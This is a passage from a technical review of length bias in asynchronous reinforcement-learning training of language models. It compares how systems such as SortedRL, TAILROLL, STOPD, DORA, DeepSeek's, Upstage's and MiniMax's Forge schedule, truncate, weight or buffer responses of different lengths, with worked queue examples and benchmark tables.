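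On its own, this method would produce what Zhang and colleagues call "a bias toward shorter responses in the collected data", because new easy prompts would keep arriving and their responses would finish before those to hard prompts. SortedRL therefore loads a fixed pool of prompts, 512 in the maths experiments, and trains on 128 responses at a time, loading no new prompts until the model has trained on every prompt in the pool. Responses get longer from batch to batch within each pool, then are short again when the next pool begins.

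SortedRL can handle unfinished responses in two ways. Its "on-policy" mode discards the partial text and restarts the prompt with the updated model, as RollPacker does with queued prompts. Its "partial" mode continues the text, as APRIL does. The idle share of generation capacity fell from 74 percent to 5.8 percent in on-policy mode and 3.4 percent in partial mode. Throughput rose by 39.5 percent in partial mode but only 7.6 percent in on-policy mode, because much of the time recovered there goes into generating text that is discarded before training.

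The first experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. The on-policy mode matched the standard method's score with about 41 percent fewer training samples. In the partial mode, response lengths exploded early in the run and performance never recovered. Zhou and colleagues saw the reverse, with such explosions only in runs without continuation. Saving partial responses therefore doesn't reliably prevent or cause this failure.

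The second experiment trained a 32-billion-parameter model on maths problems. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, after 600 updates.

| Benchmark | Standard method | SortedRL, restarting | SortedRL, continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.7 | 23.3 | 20.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 63.1 | 69.8 | 63.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.5 | 47.8 | 43.8 |
| MATH500 | 76.2 | 79.2 | 79.0 |
| Minerva | 29.0 | 30.9 | 30.2 |
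| GSM8K | 95.2 | 92.0 | 93.6 |

Restarting gave the best results on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems and the easiest of the six. The largest gain Zhang and colleagues report, 18.4 percent, is the relative improvement on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points.

The maths results do not show that the short-first order helped, because SortedRL also trained on fresher data. The standard method generated 512 responses and used them for four successive updates, so by the fourth update its data was three updates old. SortedRL's on-policy mode generated fresh responses for each update. Zhang and colleagues also tried generating all the responses first and then sorting them by length. This learned less efficiently than SortedRL, so sorting without fresh data was not enough to match it. They reported no maths run with fresh data in random order.

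The logic puzzles are better evidence for sorting, because there the standard method did use fresh, unsorted responses for every update. Part of the benefit may come from the baseline, which in this experiment was the average reward of the whole batch, not of one prompt's group. In a mixed batch, long responses to hard puzzles tend to score below average, so training makes them less likely. In a sorted batch, the system compares them mostly with other long responses, which removes some of this pressure against length. That would fit the paper's observation that, at similar validation scores, models trained with SortedRL wrote longer responses than models trained the standard way, even though SortedRL trains on short responses first.

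### The case against discarding

Hu and colleagues criticize both RollPacker and SortedRL in the *DORA* paper, arguing that a training system should not abandon any response. They describe launching extra responses and discarding the surplus as "significant length-biased sampling" that "may ultimately compromise model convergence". They also object that it loses valuable training data and distorts the group comparisons GRPO depends on. *DORA* too launches more responses than one update needs, but it lets slow ones finish under the model that started them.

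Hu and colleagues did not measure the harm from discarding slow responses. They compared *DORA* with a system that waits for every response, one that trains on data from the previous step, and one that continues unfinished responses under newer models. None of these systems discards slow responses.

The defence of RollPacker and SortedRL is that they postpone slow prompts rather than discard them. Gao and colleagues built RollPacker's queue so that every slow prompt would eventually enter training, and SortedRL's fixed pool has the same purpose. In both systems, a slow prompt reaches the trainer a few updates late. This defence holds for prompts, but it does not cover the two slowest responses that RollPacker drops from most groups. It only partly covers restarted prompts, whose new responses may be shorter than the ones they replace.

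The clearest measurement of the harm comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested SortedRL without the fixed pool. This version launched many prompts, trained on the first few responses to finish, and kept loading new prompts. Its validation score stalled below 1, whereas both the full system and the standard method reached 2 in the main logic-puzzle experiment. A pool of two batches of prompts gave results close to the standard method, but a pool of eight made the model learn noticeably worse, because the trainer received several batches of short responses before any long ones.

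So selecting the fastest responses can stop a model from improving, at least when the selection is severe and the slow prompts never return. The test is weaker evidence about milder selection such as RollPacker's. It also doesn't show whether the damage came from losing hard prompts or from losing long responses to the prompts that remained. Running RollPacker with and without its extra responses would help separate these two causes, but when Gao and colleagues made that comparison, they reported only generation time.

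## Stopping responses before they end: TAILROLL and random stopping with reweighting

RollPacker drops the two slowest responses from nearly every group it completes in a short round. A scheduler could discard far less by stopping only the few responses that hold up the whole step. Gholipour and colleagues built this rule into TAILROLL and measured how the reward changed as they let it stop more responses. For distillation, Zhang and colleagues instead stop responses at random points and give the remaining text extra weight, so that long responses keep their full influence on average.

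### TAILROLL's stopping rule

TAILROLL first tries to speed up slow responses by moving them from busy engines to idle ones. A moved response continues from where it was, under the same version of the model, so moving it doesn't change what the model learns from. Once each remaining response has an engine to itself, moving them no longer helps, and the scheduler considers stopping some. It may stop a response only if all of these conditions hold:

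1. Fewer than half as many responses are running as at the busiest point of the step.
2. The response is among the 5 percent of running responses with the most work left, and has at least 1.5 times as much left as the first response outside that 5 percent.
3. At least three other responses in its group have finished.
4. It already has at least 128 tokens.
5. The scheduler has not yet reached its cap for the step, which by default is 5 percent of the largest number of responses running at once.

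Nobody knows in advance how long a running response will be, so the scheduler has to estimate the remaining work. Gholipour and colleagues do not explain how it does this.

The third condition protects the group comparison that GRPO relies on. In the default group of four, stopping one response leaves three to compare, but those three may all have the same reward, and then the model learns nothing from them. If each response is right half the time, all the rewards match one time in eight with four responses and one time in four with three. The researchers suggest that a later version could check how much the rewards of the finished responses differ before stopping any others. The condition is weaker in larger groups, since the scheduler could stop five responses out of eight once the other three had finished, subject to the cap.

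Gholipour and colleagues give two descriptions of what happens to the partial text. In explaining the rule, they write that the system returns a shortened response "with the loss masked past the last token", which, read literally, keeps the partial text in the loss and masks only the empty space after it. In the abstract and results, they write that the system masks the partial text itself, and their overhead figures count its tokens as excluded from the loss. The second description is probably correct, because it appears more often and matches those figures.

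An unfinished response has no final answer, so an exact-match checker would presumably give it a reward of zero. Keeping its text in the loss would then teach the model to avoid similar responses. In the two-length example, if the system stopped one long response in ten, masking the stopped responses would lower the push toward long responses from +0.10 to +0.095, while training on them as failures would lower it to +0.08. If the system stopped one in five, the figures would be +0.089 and +0.06.

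### What happened when the cap rose

Gholipour and colleagues tested the stopping rule on problems from AMC12, an American high-school mathematics competition. They trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, for 40 steps with groups of eight responses, each limited to about 8,000 tokens. They ran each setting once.

| Cap on stopped responses | Mean training reward | Change in generation time |
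|---|---|---|
| No stopping | 0.779 | |
| 2 percent | 0.830 | −18.9% |
| 5 percent | 0.823 | −25.0% |
| 10 percent | 0.758 | +9.3% |

The researchers did not isolate the cause of the decline at 10 percent. They say it is consistent with removing long responses that still carried useful training signal, and caution that their results do not show that stopping responses leaves learning unaffected in general.

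The generation times are another reason for caution. Stopping more responses cannot by itself make generation slower, so something else must have differed in the run with the 10 percent cap. The model may have started writing longer responses, either because of the stopping or by chance. The improvement at 2 percent is also hard to explain, because stopping so few responses should not raise the reward by 0.05. If that increase was mostly chance, chance could also explain the decrease of 0.02 at 10 percent.

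These figures are all training rewards, which can rise or fall depending on which responses the system drops. Gholipour and colleagues report no held-out test and do not say whether stopped responses count in the average. Leaving them out could change the average by as much as the table shows. Suppose stopping had no effect on learning, every stopped response would have been wrong, and the average left them out. Stopping 5 percent of responses would then raise the reward from 0.779 to 0.820, close to the measured 0.823. But under the same assumptions, the reward would be 0.795 at the 2 percent cap and 0.866 at the 10 percent cap, so they do not fit the whole table.

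If stopped responses counted as zeros, the measured reward would instead be too low. It would fall to 0.758 at the 10 percent cap if about one in five of the stopped responses would have been correct when finished. Both calculations assume that the scheduler stopped as many responses as the cap allowed, but the researchers do not report how many it stopped on AMC12.

The averaging period adds to the uncertainty. Gholipour and colleagues average the reward over the final 40 steps of a run they describe as 40 steps long, so the averages include early steps, when the models had hardly had time to diverge.

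Their other comparisons combined stopping with moving responses between engines. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the full system had a mean reward of 0.768, against 0.730 for the standard one. Over the last 20 steps the gap was smaller, at 0.864 against 0.841. The wider gap earlier in training could mean that the model learned faster at first, but it could also come from a difference in accounting or from luck.

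A 300-step run on a different workload ended with nearly equal rewards, 0.763 with the full system and 0.761 without it. This provides little evidence about the effect of stopping, because the researchers did not measure how often the system stopped responses during the run. When they replayed response lengths from the same workload, the scheduler stopped only about one response every 17 steps.

### Random stopping in distillation

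Zhang and colleagues call their method stochastic truncated on-policy distillation, or STOPD. A student model writes the responses and learns from a teacher's feedback on every token. The random stopping points do not depend on how long a response would have been or how busy the hardware is, so the method does not select responses by completion time.

To limit the largest weights, STOPD divides the maximum length of $L$ tokens into blocks of $K$ tokens. For each response, it picks a position at random, with every position equally likely, and lets the student write until the end of the block containing that position. If the student finishes earlier, the response ends there. A response that is long enough to reach token $t$ keeps that token with probability

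$$p_t = \frac{L - K\lfloor (t-1)/K \rfloor}{L}$$

where $\lfloor (t-1)/K \rfloor$ is the number of complete blocks before the token. STOPD multiplies the token's loss by $1/p_t$, the inverse-probability weight.

In the mathematics experiments, $L$ was 16,384 and $K$ was 128. Tokens in the first block always survived and had a weight of 1. Just past the halfway point, tokens survived half the time and had a weight of 2, and at three quarters of the limit the weight was 4. One response in 128 could continue into the last block, where the weight was 128.

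The weights preserve the expected sum of the token gradients, but the standard method also divides this sum by the number of tokens in the batch. With STOPD, that number is unknown because some responses are stopped early, so the method divides by an estimate from the previous batch. On average, the update has the right direction but may be slightly too large or too small. For example, if responses grew by 2 percent from one step to the next, the update would be about 2 percent too large.

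Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher for 250 steps, using three seeds. The first 25 steps used complete responses. The table shows percent accuracy on tests outside the training data. The mathematics tests allowed responses up to twice as long as in training.

| Task | Fewer tokens generated | Training speedup | Accuracy before training | Trained on complete responses | Trained with random stopping |
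|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 34% | 1.8× | 11.7 | 30.1 | 29.4 |
| Code | 48% | 2.2× | 21.8 | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| Following instructions | 25% | 1.3× | 15.6 | 59.8 | 60.1 |

The results held for larger models. A 30-billion-parameter student with a 235-billion-parameter teacher scored 57.2 percent in mathematics with random stopping and 56.9 percent without it. Random stopping made training 1.5 times as fast.

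The expected saving grows with response length, from about a quarter of the tokens for a response that would have reached half the limit to nearly half for one that would have reached the limit. The time saving can be larger, because the model processes more preceding text for each later token. In mathematics, generating 34 percent fewer tokens was about twice as fast.

However, random stopping barely shortens the longest response in a batch. In the mathematics experiments, the longest response shrank by a factor of only 1.03 to 1.09, because a large batch usually includes at least one response that is allowed to run almost to the limit. STOPD therefore saves time mainly by reducing the load on the engines, and still has to wait for a straggler. TAILROLL stops stragglers, but the chance that a given response would be allowed to finish is unknown, so the method cannot correct for the ones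 it stops.

Random stopping also makes training noisier. With random stopping and 256 responses per batch, the loss at each step typically differed by 7.5 percent from the average loss of the steps before and after it, compared with 2.1 percent for complete responses. Quadrupling the batch from 128 to 512 responses halved this variation for STOPD, from 12.2 to 6.0 percent.

With wider blocks of 2,048 tokens, no weight could exceed 8, and the student still generated 28.6 percent fewer tokens in mathematics. Accuracy was similar at all four block widths that Zhang and colleagues tried.

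These experiments compare random stopping only with complete generation. They show that a student can learn about as well from weighted, incomplete responses as from complete ones, but they don't measure how much worse the student would have done without the weights.

### When the reward arrives only at the end

STOPD works only if removing the rest of a response leaves the loss on its earlier tokens unchanged, which is not true of most reinforcement learning. In GRPO, every token's loss includes the advantage, which depends on the final answer. A stopped response has no final answer, so none of its tokens can contribute to learning, and extra weight on the surviving tokens cannot replace the missing reward.

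One alternative is to finish and score every response, then cut it at a random point before updating the model. In *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with GRPO, using inverse-probability weights. They compared it with training on all tokens and with always keeping only the first half of each response, unweighted, and ran each method five times. On MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 76.8 percent after training on all tokens, 76.4 percent with weighted random cuts, and 63.3 percent with the fixed cut.

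All three methods scored complete responses, so the difference came from how the update used them. In the fixed-cut runs, the second half of every response could never enter the loss, so no weighting could have restored it. The researchers did not report random cuts without weights, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the weights from the benefit of varying the stopping point.

The results were less clear for an older model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its mean accuracy was higher with random cuts than with standard GRPO on MATH500, but lower on AIME 2024 (17.0 percent against 25.9). Results also varied much more between runs on both tests.

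For Qwen3-8B, random cuts reduced the time spent on the update by 29 percent and peak memory use by 18 percent. The method does not shorten generation directly, since every response has to finish before it can be scored. Yet the time for the rest of the training step also fell, from about 317 to 180 seconds, which is surprising because Sang and colleagues describe generation as unchanged. The model may have begun to write shorter responses during training, which would mean that the method affected length.

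*PS-PPO* makes the same kind of cut after scoring, but chooses the survival probabilities for each prompt. It keeps more of the text where the final reward is still uncertain. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on an average of 128 tokens per response gave a mean accuracy of 37.9 percent across six mathematics tests. Reducing the average to 64 tokens lowered accuracy to 34.0 percent. Keeping fewer tokens required larger weights, which added noise.

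Another approach is to end the stopped response with an answer. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes JET, which adds a short sentence telling the model to stop thinking, followed by a final answer. The trainer can then score the shortened response without generating the rest. The paper argues that the added text hardly disturbs the update, because it contains few tokens and clipping limits their effect.

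That argument is about the stability of training, not whether stopping a response early changes its reward. A model might have the wrong answer halfway through its reasoning and correct it later. Scoring the early answer rewards reasoning that reaches a correct answer quickly, which suits JET's aim of reducing overthinking. A system that stopped responses only to save time would add the same preference for short reasoning as a side effect.

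### Gaining weight by finishing early

Weights can also create length bias in a system that doesn't drop slow responses. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, found this while training a student model on its own answers without checking whether they were correct. Their method generates 16 candidate answers to each prompt in parallel and gives more weight to those to which a fixed teacher model assigns higher probability. It targets the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power above one, making likely answers even more likely.

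The method calculates each candidate's weight as the answer grows, and the weight tends to fall with every token, especially where the teacher is uncertain. When a candidate finishes, its weight stops falling while the weights of the others continue to fall. If each token lowered the weight by 1 percent, for example, a candidate that finished 100 tokens before an otherwise similar one would end up with about 2.7 times the other's weight.

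When the weights of the unfinished candidates become too uneven, the system discards low-weight candidates and copies high-weight ones, so a long answer may be discarded before it reaches its conclusion. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues warn that for long chains of reasoning, this would train the model to stop early, and the loss curve would not show it.

At each step, their correction lowers the weight of every finished candidate by the average amount that the unfinished ones lose. To test this, they used the same model as student and teacher, so that any preference for length would come from how the method calculated the weights. Without the correction, the candidates' weighted average length was 25.9 tokens shorter than their ordinary average length. With it, the weighted average was 0.13 tokens longer.

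The correction also changes what the student learns to imitate. The power distribution penalizes uncertainty at every token, so it tends to favour short answers even when all the candidates are complete. The correction penalizes finished candidates for tokens they never generated, which removes some of this preference too, but it follows the original target less closely.

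## Short responses in the first batches of asynchronous training: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Solar Open 2

An asynchronous system can train on too many short responses even if it never stops or drops a long one. At the start of a run, all the responses begin together, so the short ones finish first and fill the first batches. The Chinese company DeepSeek and the South Korean company Upstage both described this effect in 2026, and each built remedies into its training system.

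### A queue with 100 slots

Suppose the generation engines work on 100 responses at a time and replace each one as soon as it finishes. The engines in *INTELLECT-3* also keep a constant number of responses in progress this way. Suppose also that half of the responses they start are short and take 1 time unit, and the other half are long and take 10.

At the start, about 50 slots hold short responses and 50 hold long ones. After one time unit, the 50 short responses finish. Half of their replacements are long, so 75 slots hold long responses. After two units, another 25 short responses finish, and about 88 slots hold long ones. After nine units, nearly 100 short responses have finished, but no long ones. The first 50 long responses finish at time 10.

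If a trainer took these responses in order of arrival, in batches of 100, long responses would make up none of the first batch, 75 percent of the second, 26 percent of the third and 68 percent of the fourth. The share fluctuates because long responses that start together also finish together. These fluctuations shrink over time, and would shrink sooner if lengths varied more smoothly.

After that, the finished responses return to an even mix, about nine of each kind per time unit, because the engines launch both kinds equally often and every response eventually finishes. Long responses still occupy about 91 slots, because each lasts ten units, while short ones occupy about nine. In general, if a share $f(L)$ of launches takes time $L$, and the average launch takes $\bar{L}$, those launches occupy a share $f(L)\,L/\bar{L}$ of the slots.

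Discarding unfinished work therefore discards mostly long responses. It would remove about ten long responses for every short one once the queue has settled, and three for every one just after the first time unit. It also empties the queue, so the start-up effect begins again. A system that cleared its engines every 20 time units would train on about 39 percent long responses for as long as it ran, and one that cleared them every nine units would never train on a long response. Mistral's engineers avoided this in *Magistral* by sending new weights to the engines without discarding the responses in progress, though they describe no separate step for the first batches.

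If the engines never discard a response, the start-up effect is limited. In the example, once the queue has settled, finished short responses outnumber finished long ones by about 82, and this surplus stays the same for the rest of the run. It would dominate a first batch of 100 but make up less than 1 percent of a batch of 10,000. The effect is therefore largest when many responses are in progress at once and batches are small.

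If the trainer accepts only complete groups of responses to the same prompt, the first groups to arrive come from prompts that the model answers briefly every time. *TailSieve* found that most of the variation in length lies between prompts, so much of the start-up effect should remain, but mainly as a surplus of easy prompts.

### How DeepSeek launches new prompts

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 552-billion-parameter model and the asynchronous system that DeepSeek used for nearly all of its reinforcement learning. Generation and training alternate on the same GPUs, whereas *Miles v0.1* will not start a fully asynchronous run unless each has its own GPUs. When enough responses have finished, DeepSeek's system interrupts the rest, updates the model, and resumes the interrupted responses from the exact token where they stopped. It saves their internal state, so these interruptions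 do not empty the queue.

Each task has a limit on the number of responses in progress, and the system tries to stay at that limit. It counts individual finished responses, so if the next prompt needs a group of eight, the system launches it as soon as eight more responses have finished, even if they come from eight different groups.

DeepSeek's engineers first tried two other rules. One launched several extra batches at the start and then added a whole batch after each training step. This caused severe oscillations in the training metrics, which the engineers attribute to launching work in units that were too big. The queue example suggests how that could happen. When a whole batch launches at once, its short responses arrive before its long ones, which repeats the start-up effect on a small scale.

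The other rule launched a new prompt whenever a whole group finished, so it stalled easily while waiting for the slowest response in a group. In the queue example, if lengths within a group of eight were independent, only one group in 256 would be entirely short. The rest would take 10 time units each, with half their slots empty on average for nine of those units, so about 45 percent of capacity would be idle. Responses to the same prompt are usually more similar in length than this, which would reduce the waste.

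The rule DeepSeek kept solves the idle-slot problem, but it produces much the same queue as in the example, with a surplus of short responses at the start. DeepSeek therefore added two remedies.

The engineers can limit how many responses from each dataset are in progress at once. The number that finish per time unit is the number in progress divided by the time each takes. If all the short responses in the example came from one dataset and all the long ones from another, limits of 9 and 91 slots would produce nearly equal numbers of each. The engineers present this as an indirect remedy that regulates the mix once the queue has settled, which is consistent with the arithmetic. At the start, nine slots would still produce 81 short responses before the first long one finished, compared with nearly 100 without the limits. The short responses would arrive more gradually, though, and a trainer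 that waited until time 10 would have an almost even mix. The limits also cannot correct an imbalance within a single dataset.

The system can also discard short responses that return early. The engineers write that this smooths the transition to the settled mix of lengths and keeps the model from overfitting to very short sequences. In the example, the system would have to discard about 50 short responses to reach an even mix at time 10, and about 82 over the whole start-up period. This wastes little computation, because generating 82 short responses takes as much as generating eight long ones. But discarding short responses after the queue has settled would skew the sample toward long ones. DeepSeek doesn't give a length cutoff or a rule for when to stop discarding.

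### How Upstage fills a buffer before training

According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, Upstage's system for the 250-billion-parameter model delays the first update until it has generated $N$ times as many responses as one batch needs, which gives long responses time to finish. Upstage does not publish the value of $N$.

At each update, the system sorts the finished responses in its buffer by length and divides them into bins. It draws one response from each bin, so every batch covers the full range of lengths. Within a bin, it takes the stalest response first because it is closest to becoming too old to use.

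The published formula sets the number of bins to the buffer size divided by the batch size. If each bin supplies one response, a buffer of 400 and a batch size of 100 would give four bins, and so a batch of four responses instead of the required 100. The description makes sense if the formula gives the number of responses in each bin, with 100 bins of four responses each.

The table applies this reading to the queue example. Four batches are generated before the first update, and the trainer is then assumed to use up the buffer before any new responses arrive.

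| Batch of 100 | Long responses, in order of arrival | Long responses, drawn from length bins |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 75% | 42% |
| Third | 26% | 42% |
| Fourth | 68% | 42% |

Upstage's method trains on the same 400 responses but spreads the long ones evenly across the four batches, so no update uses only short responses.

### The false link between length and reward

Upstage's engineers feared that training on responses in order of arrival would create "spurious correlations between response length and reward". They do not explain how this would happen. In the earlier example with only two lengths, a batch with no long responses taught the model nothing about length, as long as the baseline came from the same batch. Real responses vary more in length, and a batch with only the shorter ones can show a false link between length and reward.

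Suppose a model answers a prompt in three ways. Quick answers of 300 tokens are right 50 percent of the time, abandoned attempts of 900 tokens 30 percent, and thorough answers of 5,000 tokens 80 percent. If only the first two kinds have finished, reward appears to fall as length rises. Training then favours the 300-token answers over the 900-token ones, which is correct between those two. But if the model learns from this to stop early in general, it will also write fewer of the thorough answers, which are the most accurate. Subtracting the group's mean reward would not prevent this, because the thorough answers are missing from the group.

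The damage depends on how far the tendency towards short responses spreads and how soon the long responses arrive to correct it. In an asynchronous run, they may arrive within a few updates.

### Whether the bins restore the model's own lengths

If every bin holds the same number of responses, drawing one from each reproduces the proportions in the buffer. The buffer has a slightly smaller share of long responses than the model generates, because some long ones are still unfinished when it fills. The table therefore shows 42 percent long responses instead of 50. Generating ten batches first would raise the share to about 46 percent. A larger buffer would narrow the gap further without closing it, but the remaining gap fades as training continues and new responses arrive in an even mix.

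If each bin instead covered an equal range of lengths, long responses could be heavily overrepresented. In Gholipour and colleagues' mixed workload, for example, ten equal ranges reaching up to the 99th percentile would put more than half of the responses in the first bin, which would supply only a tenth of each batch. Upstage says the system sorts the responses and then partitions them, which fits bins with equal numbers of responses better than bins with equal ranges.

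The bins also make a difference only while the buffer holds more than one batch. Upstage's trainer takes a batch whenever enough responses are ready, so if it is faster than the generation engines, the buffer will shrink to about one batch. Each bin then holds a single response, which the system has to take.

### What the remedies cost

Upstage's method wastes no finished responses at the start, but it delays training. In the example, the first update would happen at time 22, when the buffer reaches 400 responses, instead of at about time 10. The training GPUs sit idle until then, because Upstage keeps them separate from the ones that generate text. DeepSeek's system could wait without leaving GPUs idle, since it uses the same GPUs for generation and training.

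A full buffer also makes the data older. The initial model generates everything before the first update, so with four batches in the buffer, the last would be three updates old when the trainer used it. Upstage treats a token as fresh if no more than a set number of updates have passed since the model generated it. It drops any response with too small a share of fresh tokens, and leaves the stale tokens in the remaining responses out of the loss.

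This rule keeps many long responses that a limit on the age of the oldest token would discard, but long responses are still more likely than short ones to expire in the buffer. Suppose tokens stay fresh for two updates, at least half of a response must be fresh, and a long response is written in equal parts by five successive versions of the model. When it finishes, its parts are zero to four updates old, so 60 percent of it is fresh and the trainer can use it. After two more updates in the buffer, only 20 percent is fresh and the system drops it. A short response written entirely by the latest version would still be completely fresh after the same wait. Taking the stalest response in each bin first reduces the number that expire, but if many long responses still do, the bias that the buffer was meant to remove will return. DeepSeek also excludes tokens that are too old from the loss, which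 mainly affects the early parts of long responses.

Baidu uses a stricter method for its model ERNIE 5.0. According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), the system assigns a set of prompts to each update and waits for the longest response in that set. Meanwhile, the engines work on sets for later updates, up to the capacity of the pool. In the queue example, the first update would happen at time 10 and use the 100 responses launched at time 0, 50 of each length. The mix is therefore even from the first batch, and no responses are discarded. But one very long response can still delay an update if it did not start early enough, and finished responses from later sets grow stale while they wait. This order applies throughout training, as do the restrictions in several other systems on which finished responses the trainer may fetch.

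### How much harm the start-up effect does

DeepSeek and Upstage say that the start-up effect is harmful, but neither company measured the harm. Upstage tested its model's architecture, initial weights and pre-training data in controlled comparisons, but not its buffer or length bins. DeepSeek shows that performance rose during reinforcement learning, but does not compare runs with and without its remedies. Neither company reports the lengths of the responses in its first batches, so the size of the initial skew is unknown. The detailed analyses of design choices in Baidu's report concern other parts of the model.

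In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) trained models on whichever responses finished next, one per prompt, and they describe no special treatment of the first batches. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably for 6,000 updates of 128 responses each, and its average accuracy on two years of AIME problems rose from 21.7 to 33.7 percent. This is indirect evidence that an initial surplus of short responses need not prevent a model from learning over a long run. Responses did become shorter during training, but without a matching run that used a different collection rule, it is unclear whether the first batches contributed. The test was also fairly mild, because responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, far fewer than the longest responses in the tasks for which DeepSeek and Upstage built their systems.

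Another experiment in *FlashREINFORCE* shows that a link between length and reward can quickly change a model's behaviour. The experiment continued training a tool-using model from the same checkpoint with two ways of averaging the loss. When longer responses received more weight, long failures had extra influence, and the average response grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens in about 150 updates. The average stayed near 2,500 tokens when every response had equal weight. This makes Upstage's concern about such links more plausible, although the checkpoint was already 900 steps into training and the responses became longer, not shorter.

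A developer could measure the start-up effect directly by starting several pairs of runs from the same model, using one of the remedies in only one run of each pair, and comparing accuracy and response length on held-out problems. Running the pairs for several hundred updates would show whether any early difference lasted after the long responses arrived.

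## Deciding which finished responses the trainer may use: MiniMax Forge, DORA and VenusRL

The surplus of short responses at the start of an asynchronous run fades if the engines immediately replace each finished response and the trainer eventually uses every response. MiniMax's *Forge* (2026), a post about the system that trained the company's M2.5 model, describes a version of the problem that returns later in the run. MiniMax's tasks take from seconds to hours. If the trainer always takes whichever response finishes next, a rule called first-finished-first-out, short and easy tasks dominate the data early and hard tasks arrive later in clusters. MiniMax warns that this changing mix destabilizes training and makes the gradients oscillate, but publishes no measurements of either effect.

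The clusters make sense if requests enter the queue in large batches, as MiniMax describes, because each new batch would repeat the start-up effect.

### Forge's windowed queue

MiniMax's remedy, windowed FIFO (first in, first out), restricts which finished responses the trainer may take:

1. The system puts $N$ tasks in a queue in a fixed order and generates responses to them.
2. The trainer has access to a window of $W$ tasks, starting with the earliest task it has not yet used. MiniMax gives $W = 0.3N$ as an example.
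3. Inside the window, the trainer may take any finished response, in any order.
4. Beyond the window, it may take nothing, even if a response has finished.
5. The window moves forward only when the trainer has used the task at its head.

Suppose ten tasks start together and the window covers three. Tasks 3, 6 and 8 take 5, 8 and 12 minutes, and the others take one minute each. After one minute, the trainer collects tasks 1 and 2, which moves the window to tasks 3 to 5. It collects tasks 4 and 5, but then has to wait for task 3, even though tasks 7, 9 and 10 have finished. When task 3 finishes at minute 5, the window moves to tasks 6 to 8 and the trainer can collect task 7.

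The table compares this with the two extremes for a trainer that needs two responses per update. It lists the tasks in each update and when both responses are available.

| Update | No restriction | Window of three | Strict order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 (minute 1) | 1, 2 (minute 1) | 1, 2 (minute 1) |
| Second | 4, 5 (minute 1) | 4, 5 (minute 1) | 3, 4 (minute 5) |
| Third | 7, 9 (minute 1) | 3, 7 (minute 5) | 5, 6 (minute 8) |
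| Fourth | 10, 3 (minute 5) | 6, 9 (minute 8) | 7, 8 (minute 12) |
| Fifth | 6, 8 (minute 12) | 10, 8 (minute 12) | 9, 10 (minute 12) |

Without a restriction, the first three updates contain no long task and the last contains two. With the window, each of the last three updates contains one long task. The window also doesn't have to slow training. If an update takes two minutes, the trainer finishes all five at minute 14 with the window or without a restriction, and at minute 16 in strict order.

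While a long task is at the head of the queue, the window limits the trainer to $W - 1$ of the tasks behind it. In the previous section's example with 100 slots, the surplus of short responses grew to about 82. A window of 30 would keep it below 30.

MiniMax reports that rewards rose consistently in training with responses of up to 200,000 tokens, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) lists the windowed queue as part of the system behind the whole family of models. Neither source describes a comparison run without the window. Response lengths in these runs would also be hard to interpret, because MiniMax gives a higher reward to attempts that complete a task sooner, which would make the model faster even if the collection rule had no bias.

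*LoongSage* (2026), an open-source training framework from Baidu, includes Forge's rule and two alternatives. The first has no window and accepts every group of responses as soon as it finishes, which according to the paper can cause a "length-biased sampling pathology". The second restricts which groups can start instead of which can be collected. It doesn't start a new group that is too far ahead of the oldest unfinished one, so in the worst case one slow group halts the whole system.

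LoongSage's version of Forge's rule sets the window to one training batch. A smaller window would only constrain the order of responses within the same update, and a much larger one would hardly constrain anything. If the system allows three batches to be in progress or waiting, a one-batch window covers a third of them, close to MiniMax's fraction of 0.3.

### DORA: letting each version finish its own responses

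In DORA, all finished responses reach the trainer, but they can arrive in any order. Hu and colleagues run several versions of the model side by side to avoid discarding slow responses, a practice they criticize in RollPacker, or continuing them under a newer model, as APRIL does.

The system launches more responses than an update needs, and the trainer starts work when enough have finished. Some engines then load the new weights and begin new prompts, while others keep the old weights and finish the responses they have started, so a single version of the model writes each response from beginning to end. This also saves computation, because a response can move to another engine running the same version without that engine reprocessing the existing text.

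At most $K$ versions may be active at once, and the system cannot retire the oldest until all its responses have gone to the trainer. This limits how far short responses can get ahead, much as Forge's window does. A response lasting longer than the limit allows would also delay the next version.

Running old versions of the model wastes hardware unless the system keeps reassigning it, since an engine may end up with only one or two responses to finish. DORA's scheduler divides the GPUs among the versions according to how much work each has left. When Hu and colleagues switched the scheduler off while training a 560-billion-parameter model, generation took 2.3 times as long as in synchronous training. With the scheduler on, a production run on 4,096 accelerators generated responses 3.6 times as fast as the synchronous system on mathematics and reasoning with tools, and up to 6.2 times as fast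 on agent tasks.

On 128 GPUs with a 32-billion-parameter model, DORA processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training. It was only 11 percent faster than continuing unfinished responses under newer weights, or 17 percent faster on 64 GPUs. Most of the speedup over synchronous training therefore comes from not waiting for the slowest responses, which both methods avoid.

Hu and colleagues compared training rewards over 100 steps, with $K$ set to 3, to check whether the model still learned properly. DORA's reward stayed close to that of synchronous training. Rewards ended lower when the trainer used data from the previous step or when newer versions of the model continued unfinished responses.

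Training reward is a fairer measure here than it was for TAILROLL, because DORA eventually counts every response. But the comparison ran for only 100 steps and included no held-out test. In the production run, the model's score on one customer-service benchmark rose from 47.6 to 99.3, and on two others from 70.7 to 88.6 and from 72.75 to 76.5. Those scores show that DORA can train a strong model, but Hu and colleagues report no benchmark scores from synchronous training at that scale for comparison.

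### VenusRL: speeding up the groups that are nearly done

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Venus RL* that a system can favour quick groups without starving long ones. The trainer needs complete groups. If the engines divide their time evenly among many groups, all make progress but few finish, and the trainer sits idle. VenusRL therefore concentrates on the groups predicted to finish soonest.

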